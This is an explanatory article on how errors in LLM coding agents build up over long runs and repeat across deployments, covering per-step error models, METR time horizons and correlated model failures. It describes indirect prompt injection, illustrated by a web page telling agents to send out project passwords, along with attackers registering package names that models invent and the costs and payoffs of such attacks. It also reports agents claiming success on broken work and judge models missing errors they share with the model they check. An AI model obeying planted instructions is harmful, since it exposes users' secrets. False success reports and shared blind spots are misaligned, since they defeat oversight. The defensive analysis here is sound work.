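# How errors in LLM agents compound across deployments, and how attackers exploit them cheaply

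## What LLM agents are and how they go wrong

An LLM agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so it can call tools and act on the results. A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, turns parts of that text into actions, such as opening a file, running a program, searching the web or sending a message. Software developers took up agents first, and other office workers have followed. A deployment is one installation of an agent, with its own users, data, tools and permissions. A run is one attempt at a task, from instruction to final result.

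Agents get most individual actions right, but a run may contain hundreds of actions, and a popular model operates in many deployments at once, so rare mistakes still happen often. Attackers can exploit some of these mistakes. An attacker who can predict or provoke one may be able to prepare an attack once and profit from it in many deployments.

### One run, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to give a billing program a button that exports a customer's invoices as a PDF. The harness first assembles a prompt, the full text the model will receive. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the developer's request comes last. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what comes before it: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the user, and the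 agent's working folder. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it.

The software then converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The model computes new tokens from these, and the software converts them back into text. That text is either a message to the developer or a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names a tool and gives its settings. Here the first tool call might be a command to list the project's files. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model.

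The agent continues this way, reading the code that creates invoices, looking for a library (ready-made code) that writes PDF files, installing it, writing the export function and running the project's tests. If a test fails, the error message goes into the prompt and the model produces a correction. A task may take dozens of actions, according to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, or hundreds, according to Bolin. The harness ends the run when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a note that the export button is ready, even if the button doesn't work.

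During the run, the model has only this growing text, called the context, and what it learned in training. A misreading at step three is therefore still in the context at step forty, and the model builds on it. The context also has a maximum size, called the context window, which covers both what the model reads and what it writes. When the text nears that limit, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step developers call compaction. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation may be lost in this step. If the developer said at the start to leave the tax calculation alone, that sentence may be gone by the time the agent edits the file. In Codex, the shorter version includes an encrypted item, so the developer cannot simply read it to see what is missing.

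Memory carries text from one run to the next. At the start of every session, Claude Code loads a file of project instructions and up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. These notes save work when they are correct, but a wrong note goes into the context of every later session until somebody deletes it.

Permissions set what the agent may do without asking. In principle, Claude Code can run any command that its user could run. In its manual mode, it asks before each file edit and shell command. In its automatic mode, the default for ordinary terminal sessions in recent versions, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Codex confines its own command tool to a sandbox, which restricts access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that the sandbox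 does not cover external tools that users connect. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the developer can get the old invoice code back, but it keeps no such copy of a remote database or a live service and cannot restore those the same way.

### Three ways for the run to fail

The PDF run can fail even when no outsider causes the failure or gains from it. The agent may mistake the payment date for the issue date and put some invoices under the wrong month. If the tests don't cover that case, they pass, the agent reports success in its final message, and the developer approves the change. Customers then get the wrong invoices.

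Suppose an agent needs a PDF library and asks the package registry (the public site from which developers install shared code) for a plausible name that does not exist. This mistake is usually harmless because the registry returns an error, the error goes into the context, and the model tries another name. But if an attacker has predicted that models will produce this name and has registered it, the installation succeeds and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine with the agent's permissions. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, but here it receives no error message that would lead it to correct the mistake.

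The agent might instead pick a genuine library and open a web page about it, where somebody has placed a sentence telling agents to send the project's passwords to an outside address. The page is untrusted content, meaning that neither the developer nor the agent's operator wrote or checked it. But its text enters the same context as the developer's request, and the model may act on it. This is prompt injection, and it is called indirect because the instruction arrives in material the agent reads while working. It can happen even when the agent makes no factual mistakes about the program and the invoices come out correctly.

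These failures need different remedies. Better tests, a more accurate model or a reviewer who knows the billing rules would catch the wrong month, and each improvement lasts because nobody is working against the developer. The same measures do less about the package name that the attacker registered. Even if a model invents names half as often, the attacker can still register the ones it invents most predictably. Tests that check whether the code produces a PDF may well pass, because the attacker's package can produce one. A check outside the model before anything is installed would help, for instance against a list of packages that the company has approved.

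That list does not stop the planted sentence, because the library is genuine. Making the model more accurate about code does not help much either, because the agent's mistake is about whose instructions to follow. The defender has to train the model to ignore such text, filter it out, or set permissions so that an agent that has just read a strange web page cannot send passwords anywhere. The defender also has to expect the attacker to rewrite the sentence in response, a problem that does not arise with the payment dates.

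Researchers do not always make these distinctions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) combines 27 papers on the limitations of agents, spanning 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), and sorts the failures into six clusters. Four concern ordinary work: faulty tool calls, bad plans, decline over long tasks as the context fills, and poor coordination between agents. A fifth covers measurement problems. The sixth holds safety and security failures "under adversarial or underspecified conditions", so it groups an agent under attack with one that merely received a vague request. This grouping is too coarse for choosing a remedy, because a clearer request from the developer fixes vagueness but does not stop an attacker, though it may be reasonable for a literature survey.

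Some attacks on agents exploit conventional software flaws rather than predictable mistakes by the model or planted text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four pieces of research from about ten days in July, each of which broke agents in a different way. In one, the firm Manifold Security found such a flaw in Anthropic's browser agent, which accepted a click that another browser extension had faked and began a built-in task as though the user had asked for it. The agent makes the flaw more serious because the task could read the user's e-mail, documents and calendar.

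### Average and worst-case reliability

Developers usually measure an agent's reliability by giving it a large set of tasks and counting the failures. The average failure rate is a fair guide to what ordinary users will experience, as long as their requests resemble the test tasks. If *p(x)* is the share of requests that take the form *x*, and *f(x)* is the chance that the agent fails on *x*, the average failure rate is the sum of *p(x)f(x)* over all *x*. An attacker can ignore *p(x)* and pick the input with the highest *f(x)* among those they can get to the agent, so that maximum is the relevant measure for security.

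An agent's average failure rate can be far lower than its failure rate when someone is trying to make it fail. Suppose an agent fails only when a certain odd arrangement of text appears, and then fails nine times in ten. If the arrangement appears in one request in a million, the average failure rate is 0.9 in a million. A test with 10,000 ordinary requests has about a 1 per cent chance of including the arrangement, so the agent will almost certainly get a perfect score. Anyone who discovers the arrangement can still make the agent fail nine times in ten.

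Attackers also choose the kind of failure they try to cause. They would rather make an agent disclose a password than file an invoice under the wrong month, which gains them nothing. So developers may halve the average error rate by fixing common cases without changing an attacker's chances. Conversely, an agent that fails at a third of its tasks is hard to exploit if it can reach neither secrets nor the network. The worst case is limited because the attacker controls only part of what the agent reads, and a misled agent can do only what its permissions allow.

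The two parts of the problem are how small error rates become large losses across many agents and how little an attacker must spend to profit from those errors.

A first estimate of unintended losses is the number of runs times the chance of an error per run times the average damage. The chance of an error depends on how errors multiply over the steps of a run, and the damage depends on whether many agents make the same mistake together. An attack that costs *C* to prepare, reaches *N* deployments, succeeds in a fraction *s* of them and yields *V* per success is profitable when *N × s × V* is greater than *C*. With 100,000 deployments in reach, a success rate of one in a thousand and a yield of $10, an attack is profitable if it costs less than $1,000 to prepare. An agent that resists 999 attacks in 1,000 would look excellent in most tests but would still be a profitable target in this example.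 Real values would have to be measured, and they may well differ between attacks that use registered names and attacks that use planted instructions.

### How widely agents are in use

The number of agents at work has grown quickly during 2026. On GitHub, where developers store and share code, agents wrote the first draft of more than 40 per cent of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) in September, up from 17 per cent in March, according to company figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents drafted 110 million pull requests that September, about six times as many as in March. If one in a thousand contained a serious mistake (an illustrative rate), 110,000 would be flawed, though reviewers would stop some before they reached a finished program. Total activity is also growing. Constantin reported in *GitHub Universe* (2026) that developers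 pushed code to the platform 17.9 billion times in the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

Outside researchers have to find agents by the traces they leave, and their figures are lower and older. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, estimated that between 22 and 29 per cent of projects used them in February 2026, and describes this range as more likely too low than too high. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted commits, or saved changes. In the projects it followed, the share attributable to AI rose from 1.6 per cent in December 2025 to 6.7 per cent in March 2026, excluding simpler bots. None of these percentages measures the same thing as GitHub's, but all the trends are upward. The market is also concentrated. In the same study of commits, Claude Code alone accounted for half of the 1.77 million that the researchers could attribute to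 an agent, so a weakness in it would affect far more than one company.

Use of LLM agents is spreading beyond programmers. In June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported that Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, about a fifth of them knowledge workers outside software development. At the end of September, OpenAI announced more than 35 million for Codex and ChatGPT Work together, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (IT之家, 2026). The two counts cover different products, so they can't be compared to measure growth. The larger count is about 3 per cent of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), so there is still a lot of room for growth.

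People are also giving agents longer jobs, and more of them at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found from Codex usage data that more than 10 per cent of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Over the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Someone running three such tasks at the same time is unlikely to read every step.

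Large companies are more likely than smaller ones to be scaling up agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey in which 40 per cent of respondents from organisations with annual revenues above $1 billion said they were doing so, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent.

How much these companies let agents do unsupervised is less clear. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In it, 56 per cent of respondents said they already let certain changes go into live systems after automated checks alone, without human review, or were working towards that within a year. The figure in July was 75 per cent, though a drop that large in one month may partly reflect who happened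 to answer.

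## How errors accumulate over the steps of one task

The PDF run in the previous section could take dozens or hundreds of actions, and a mistake in any of them might break the export button. The failure rate of such runs depends on their length and on the per-step error rate, the chance that a single step goes wrong.

### The basic model

Suppose a run has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened earlier, and a single wrong step ruins the run. The run then succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right completes about 90 per cent of 10-step runs but only 37 per cent of 100-step runs. At 99.9 per cent per step, it completes about 90 per cent of 100-step runs.

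Solving *pⁿ* = *s* for *n* gives the longest run that an agent completes with probability *s*, which is *n* = ln *s* / ln *p*. The chance of success falls to one half at 69 steps if the agent is 99 per cent accurate on each step, and at 693 steps if it is 99.9 per cent accurate. When the error rate is small, the number of steps at which success falls to one half is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes can complete runs about ten times as long with the same chance of success. For 99 per cent of 500-step runs to succeed, the agent can make only about one error in 50,000 steps.

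Real agents may break every assumption in this model. Their error rate may change during a run, their errors may come in clusters, and they may notice a mistake and correct it.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a task that was difficult only because it was long. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, so a model could fail only by carrying out the plan wrongly. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and had them answer without writing out any reasoning.

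All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew longer. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one wrong total did not make later turns count as wrong.

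To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context by itself lowers their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect with an error-free history. But even their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They suspect it occurs because training rewards a model for continuing a text in the likeliest way, and the likeliest continuation of a text full of mistakes may be another mistake.

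In the basic model, self-conditioning would not change the success rate, because the first error already ruins the run. It matters when the first error is small or the agent could still repair it. A coding agent that misnames one variable can fix that quickly, but if the error makes further errors more likely, the developer may end up with twenty to find.

Thinking models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show the effect. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting the result right, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The models also worked out each turn from scratch, without referring to their earlier answers.

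Reasoning also let models do far more additions in a single turn. Even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176 at a success rate of at least 80 per cent, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. In the basic model, those lengths correspond to about one error in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. These models date from 2025, and newer agents generally reason before they act, so self-conditioning in this simple form is probably a smaller problem now.

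It is less clear how much the effect matters in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that the agent had built on its own earlier mistakes in roughly 20 per cent of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33 per cent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent on ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation). These estimates depend on the researchers' judgement of why each run failed, so they are much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted errors.

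### Catching and repairing errors

Agents can correct some of their own errors, for instance after a failed test. Suppose an agent makes an error in 1 per cent of its steps but corrects 90 per cent of those errors. Uncorrected errors then remain in only 0.1 per cent of steps (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Over 100 steps, correction raises the chance of success from 37 to 90 per cent, the same gain as from a model that makes a tenth as many errors.

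This calculation assumes that checking never damages correct work. Let *e* be the error rate, *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs, and *f* the share of correct steps that it turns into errors. The error rate after checking is *e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. If *f* is 0.5 per cent, the rate in the example is about 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1, and the agent's chance of failure reaches 50 per cent after 116 steps instead of 693.

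Sinha and colleagues ran into similar trouble when they told models to recheck their totals on every turn. The Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the rechecking filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made new arithmetic mistakes while checking the old ones. Taking a majority vote over several answers at each step helped only slightly. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked better because it removed most of the old errors from the context. But this method suits a running total, where the latest figure is nearly all the model needs. If the invoice agent's older turns were deleted, it would lose the instruction to leave the tax calculation alone.

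Checks outside the model, such as a compiler or a test suite, have an advantage because they add information the model did not have. They still miss errors that nobody designed them to catch, such as the invoices filed under the wrong month. Errors also have to be repaired before they cause damage. Claude Code can restore a file, but no agent can take back an e-mail that a customer has read or a wrong figure that another agent has used. If a tenth of an agent's errors are undetectable or irreversible, repairing all the others still leaves a tenth of the original error rate.

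### Success on longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, measured how success changes with task length in more realistic work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by the time they estimated a person would need. Ten open-weight models (which anyone can download) attempted every task three times in each of two harnesses, one of which added a notepad for the agent. This produced 23,392 completed runs.

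In the plain harness, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on tasks of up to five minutes, 59.8 per cent on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5 per cent on tasks of 30 to 120 minutes, and 52.1 per cent on longer tasks. Models differed widely. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9 per cent on the shortest tasks to 79.8 per cent on the longest, and Mistral Nemo fell from 53.5 to 8.1 per cent.

The decline also depended on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit for the parts of a task that an agent completed, weighted by importance, with 1 as a perfect score:

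| Kind of work | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The time a person takes to do a task is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, which probably explains much of this difference. In a pilot, Khanal and colleagues found that a document task taking a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. An agent can load each document in one action, while a person has to read it slowly. At an illustrative 98 per cent accuracy per call, the basic model predicts 89 per cent success over 6 calls and 67 per cent over 20.

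Khanal and colleagues conclude that reliability falls faster than the basic formula predicts, but eight of the ten models they tested did better than predicted. They treat a task in the 30-to-120-minute group as four short tasks in a row, so a model that completes 76 per cent of short tasks should complete 0.76⁴, or about 33 per cent, of these. Qwen3 30B completed only 22 per cent, which supports their conclusion. Mistral 24B, one of the eight, completed 63 per cent, compared with a predicted 30 per cent.

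They attribute the steep decline to clustered errors, because an agent that has formed a wrong idea tends to stick to it. But for a given average error rate, clustering by itself raises the success rate. Suppose an agent gets confused in 2 per cent of its runs, gets half its steps wrong in those runs, and makes no other mistakes. Its average error rate is 1 per cent, yet it completes 98 per cent of 100-step runs, compared with 37 per cent under the basic model. Sticking to a wrong idea lowers the success rate only to the extent that it stops the agent from correcting its mistakes.

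Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed before finishing the first part in 1 per cent of the shortest tasks and 25 per cent of the longest. Agents that fail this early have had less time to accumulate errors. The harness also cut off runs that took too many steps or read too much text, so some failures on long tasks may have been slow runs that were otherwise going well.

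The harness inserted the agent's notes into every prompt, but Khanal and colleagues found that on tasks of more than 30 minutes, none of the ten models did better with the notepad and six did worse. They attribute this to the steps and context used up by writing and rereading the notes. The notepad is one simple design, and better-organised memory might help, but these results are a reason not to assume that an agent with more notes will make fewer mistakes.

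### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measurements of the task lengths agents can handle. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating success to length. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

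The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that these results look like the basic model, with minutes of human work in place of steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, which statisticians call a constant hazard rate. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. Each further *h* minutes of work halves the chance of success, just as each half-life halves the amount of a radioactive substance.

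Under this model, an agent's half-life *h*, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, determines its success rate at every other length. The agent completes 80 per cent of tasks of length *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about a third of *h*, and 99 per cent of tasks of length *h*/69. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would thus complete 80 per cent of tasks that take a little over three hours, and 99 per cent of tasks that take just under nine minutes.

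METR's estimates for GPT-5, which tdo (2025) quoted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, do not fit a constant hazard well. METR put the 50 per cent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80 per cent horizon at 25 minutes. A constant hazard implies that the second should be 0.32 times the first, but it is only 0.18 times, so the model did worse on short tasks than expected.

Ord changed position in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after accepting another researcher's reanalysis of METR's data. The reanalysis used the Weibull curve, in which the chance of success is exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ). Here *λ* sets the time scale and *k* sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is less than 1. The estimates of *k* for AI agents were all significantly below 1 and clustered around 0.6. For humans *k* was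 about 0.37, so a person with the same 50 per cent horizon as an agent would do better than the agent on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an account that does not involve a chain of steps at all. It treats the task as an opponent with a rating, much like a chess player's. In the simplest version, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h* / (*h* + *t*), so length measures how hard the task is. For GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the three accounts give different lengths at higher standards of reliability:

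| Model of failure | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Length as a difficulty rating | 34 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Declining hazard, *k* = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |

The estimate from a declining hazard comes closest to METR's 25 minutes, but that figure also comes from a fitted curve, and one model is weak evidence. Ord reports that a more flexible version of the rating curve, the one METR uses, fits the full data slightly better than the Weibull curve does. The two can differ twentyfold in their estimates of the 99 per cent horizon, and it is unclear from the data which is right. METR doesn't publish that horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure it. This gap matters because a company that wants agents to work unsupervised will usually care more about 99 per cent reliability than about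 50.

A falling hazard can come from mixing easy and hard tasks, even if the agent does not become more careful as it works. For example, an agent might have an error rate of 0.1 per cent per step on half of its tasks and 5 per cent on the other half. It would complete 79 per cent of 10-step tasks, 46 per cent of 100-step tasks and 30 per cent of 500-step tasks. A constant rate equal to the average of the two would give 77 per cent, 8 per cent and practically zero. The combined success rate drops quickly at first and then more slowly, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

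There is good evidence that METR's tasks are mixed in this way. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examined repeated runs across 228 tasks and 26 models. An agent's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent expected if task length alone determined the chance of success and runs were independent.

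So the basic model poorly predicts what happens when an agent retries a task. At a 50 per cent success rate, it predicts that a second attempt will succeed on half of the failed tasks, but if the agent can never do those tasks, every second attempt will fail. However, a developer learns much more from testing an agent on the actual task than from the average success rate for tasks of that length.

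Nguyen and Fithian also found that task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI models as the time a human needs rises from 2 to 30 minutes, but below and above that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

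### How far small improvements go

Sinha and colleagues emphasise that the basic model also gives grounds for optimism, because when accuracy is already high, a small gain per step greatly extends the tasks an agent can finish. Raising accuracy from 98.9 to 99.5 per cent roughly doubles the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, from 64 steps to 128. The next doubling takes only about another quarter of a percentage point. The length of tasks an agent can finish can therefore grow exponentially even when progress on single-step tests looks slow.

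Measurements from 2025 and 2026 fit this reading. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had been doubling every 131 days since 2023. That same month, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure such models.

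*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, that is more than 17 times GPT-5's horizon. If each minute of human work counts as one step, the basic model implies that accuracy per step rose from about 99.5 to 99.97 per cent. The comparison is rough because the task suite has changed since GPT-5, but it shows how much a gain of about half a percentage point per step can lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

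These gains are clearest where a program can check the answer. The models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Automatic checks let developers train models on a task and help agents notice errors while working, so work without them is likely to have more errors and fewer repairs.

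Horizons on everyday work seem to be much shorter too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) extrapolated METR-style horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with data on the same models' internal use at OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation. But METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, which depends on earlier conversations and knowledge of a particular project. It also warns that agents do worse on messier tasks.

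People also give better agents longer tasks, as the rise in day-long tasks among Codex users shows. If the error rate halves while the number of steps doubles, the success rate stays about the same (0.99¹⁰⁰ and 0.995²⁰⁰ are both about 37 per cent). In the basic model, even an agent that leaves one unrepaired error per 10,000 steps will leave at least one in about 4.9 per cent of 500-step runs.

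## Why copies of one model repeat the same mistake

Every copy of a coding agent has the same parameters, so wording that misleads one copy will probably mislead most of them. If developers at a thousand companies each ask the agent for an invoice export in similar words, and those words lead one copy to confuse the payment date with the issue date, most of the companies will probably send out wrong invoices, rather than the few that random errors would affect. This is a common-cause error, a mistake that several agents make together because they share a model, an input or a tool.

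### Expected failures and their spread

Common causes do not change how many failures to expect. If each of *N* runs fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *Np*, whether or not the runs fail together. But common causes do change how far the actual number is likely to be from *Np*. Let *r* be the correlation between any two runs, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always share the same outcome. Each run contributes *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance of the number of failures, and each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of runs contributes *rp*(1 − *p*). The total is

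variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. With 1,000 runs and a 1 per cent chance of failure, the expected number of failures is always ten, but the standard deviation depends heavily on *r*:

| Correlation between runs | Standard deviation of the number of failures |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 31.6 |
| 1 | 99.5 |

Independent failures even out as the number of runs grows. Over a million independent runs, the standard deviation of the number of failures is 0.01 per cent of the runs. If failures have a correlation of 0.1 between runs, it is still about 3 per cent, and adding more runs will not reduce it.

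The same correlation can come from different patterns of failure. For example, runs might fail independently in nine batches out of ten, while in the tenth all 1,000 runs share one outcome, which is failure 1 per cent of the time. The correlation is then 0.1, and one batch in 1,000 fails completely. An operator could watch hundreds of batches without seeing a complete failure.

Whether failures are spread out or arrive together doesn't matter much to a company whose losses are proportional to the number of failures and that can absorb the losses from a bad day. It matters more when repairs take staff time. A team that can correct 20 faulty exports a day can easily handle ten every day, but it will fall behind if a thousand arrive on one day.

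### How often models fail together

There is strong evidence that copies of one model fail on the same tasks. In the METR data described in the previous section, an agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83 per cent of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents in which one handed its work to the other. The study covered 18,000 missions, scored by fixed rules instead of a model's judgement, and its hypotheses were registered in advance. When both agents used the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the missions where at least one failed. For two agents that each fail a third of the time, independently of each other, that figure would be only 20 per cent.

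The correlation between the two agents' failures was 0.92. Some of this may come from the handoff, because the second agent works from the first one's output. The comparison between pairs is better evidence of shared weaknesses. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association, but using one from another company made no further difference, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted it would. They also warn that these correlations depend on how often each agent fails, so comparing pairs with different failure rates can be misleading.

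The correlation of 0.92 is between two agents on the same mission. Agents at different companies mostly do different work, so *r* across all of a model's deployments must be much lower, and this experiment does not measure it. But even a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation for 1,000 runs, compared with independent runs.

Different models also share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards: Hugging Face's, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60 per cent on Helm, averaged across pairs of models. Random guesses among the wrong options would have matched 13 per cent and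 33 per cent of the time, respectively.

Two models were more likely to make the same errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models were also more likely to share errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

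In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, using a measure that corrects for chance. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. The corrected measure is (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ), where *c*ₒ is the observed agreement and *c*ₑ is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with others in its group from different developers.

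Both studies used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their evidence overlaps. The models are at least about two years old, and multiple-choice questions are unlike most agents' work. Some wrong options may be tempting, and if so, people would probably also agree on them more often than chance. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. The cause matters little to a company that uses one model to check another, because the checker will miss the shared error either way.

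Both teams observed such misses when they used models as judges. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 per cent to Qwen2.5-7B's 41. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers that match their own.

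Attackers also benefit from shared errors. Five different models may invent the same package name, and an instruction planted for one model may work on another, so an attack can spread even among companies that use different models.

### Monoculture and its critics

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many people or companies relying on the same algorithm, by analogy with a farmer who plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argued that monoculture can do harm even when nothing comparable to a disease occurs.

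In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, whereas a second firm that ranks the candidates itself makes a fresh assessment with its own errors.

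Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is better on average than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the firms' own rankings. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm is better off ranking for itself. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where this firm does equally well either way. By the second condition, the firm would do better with its own ranking if the competitor also ranked for itself, so both firms would do better if neither used the algorithm than if both did. But once the algorithm becomes very slightly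 more accurate, each firm does best to use it whatever the other does, and both end up with worse hires on average.

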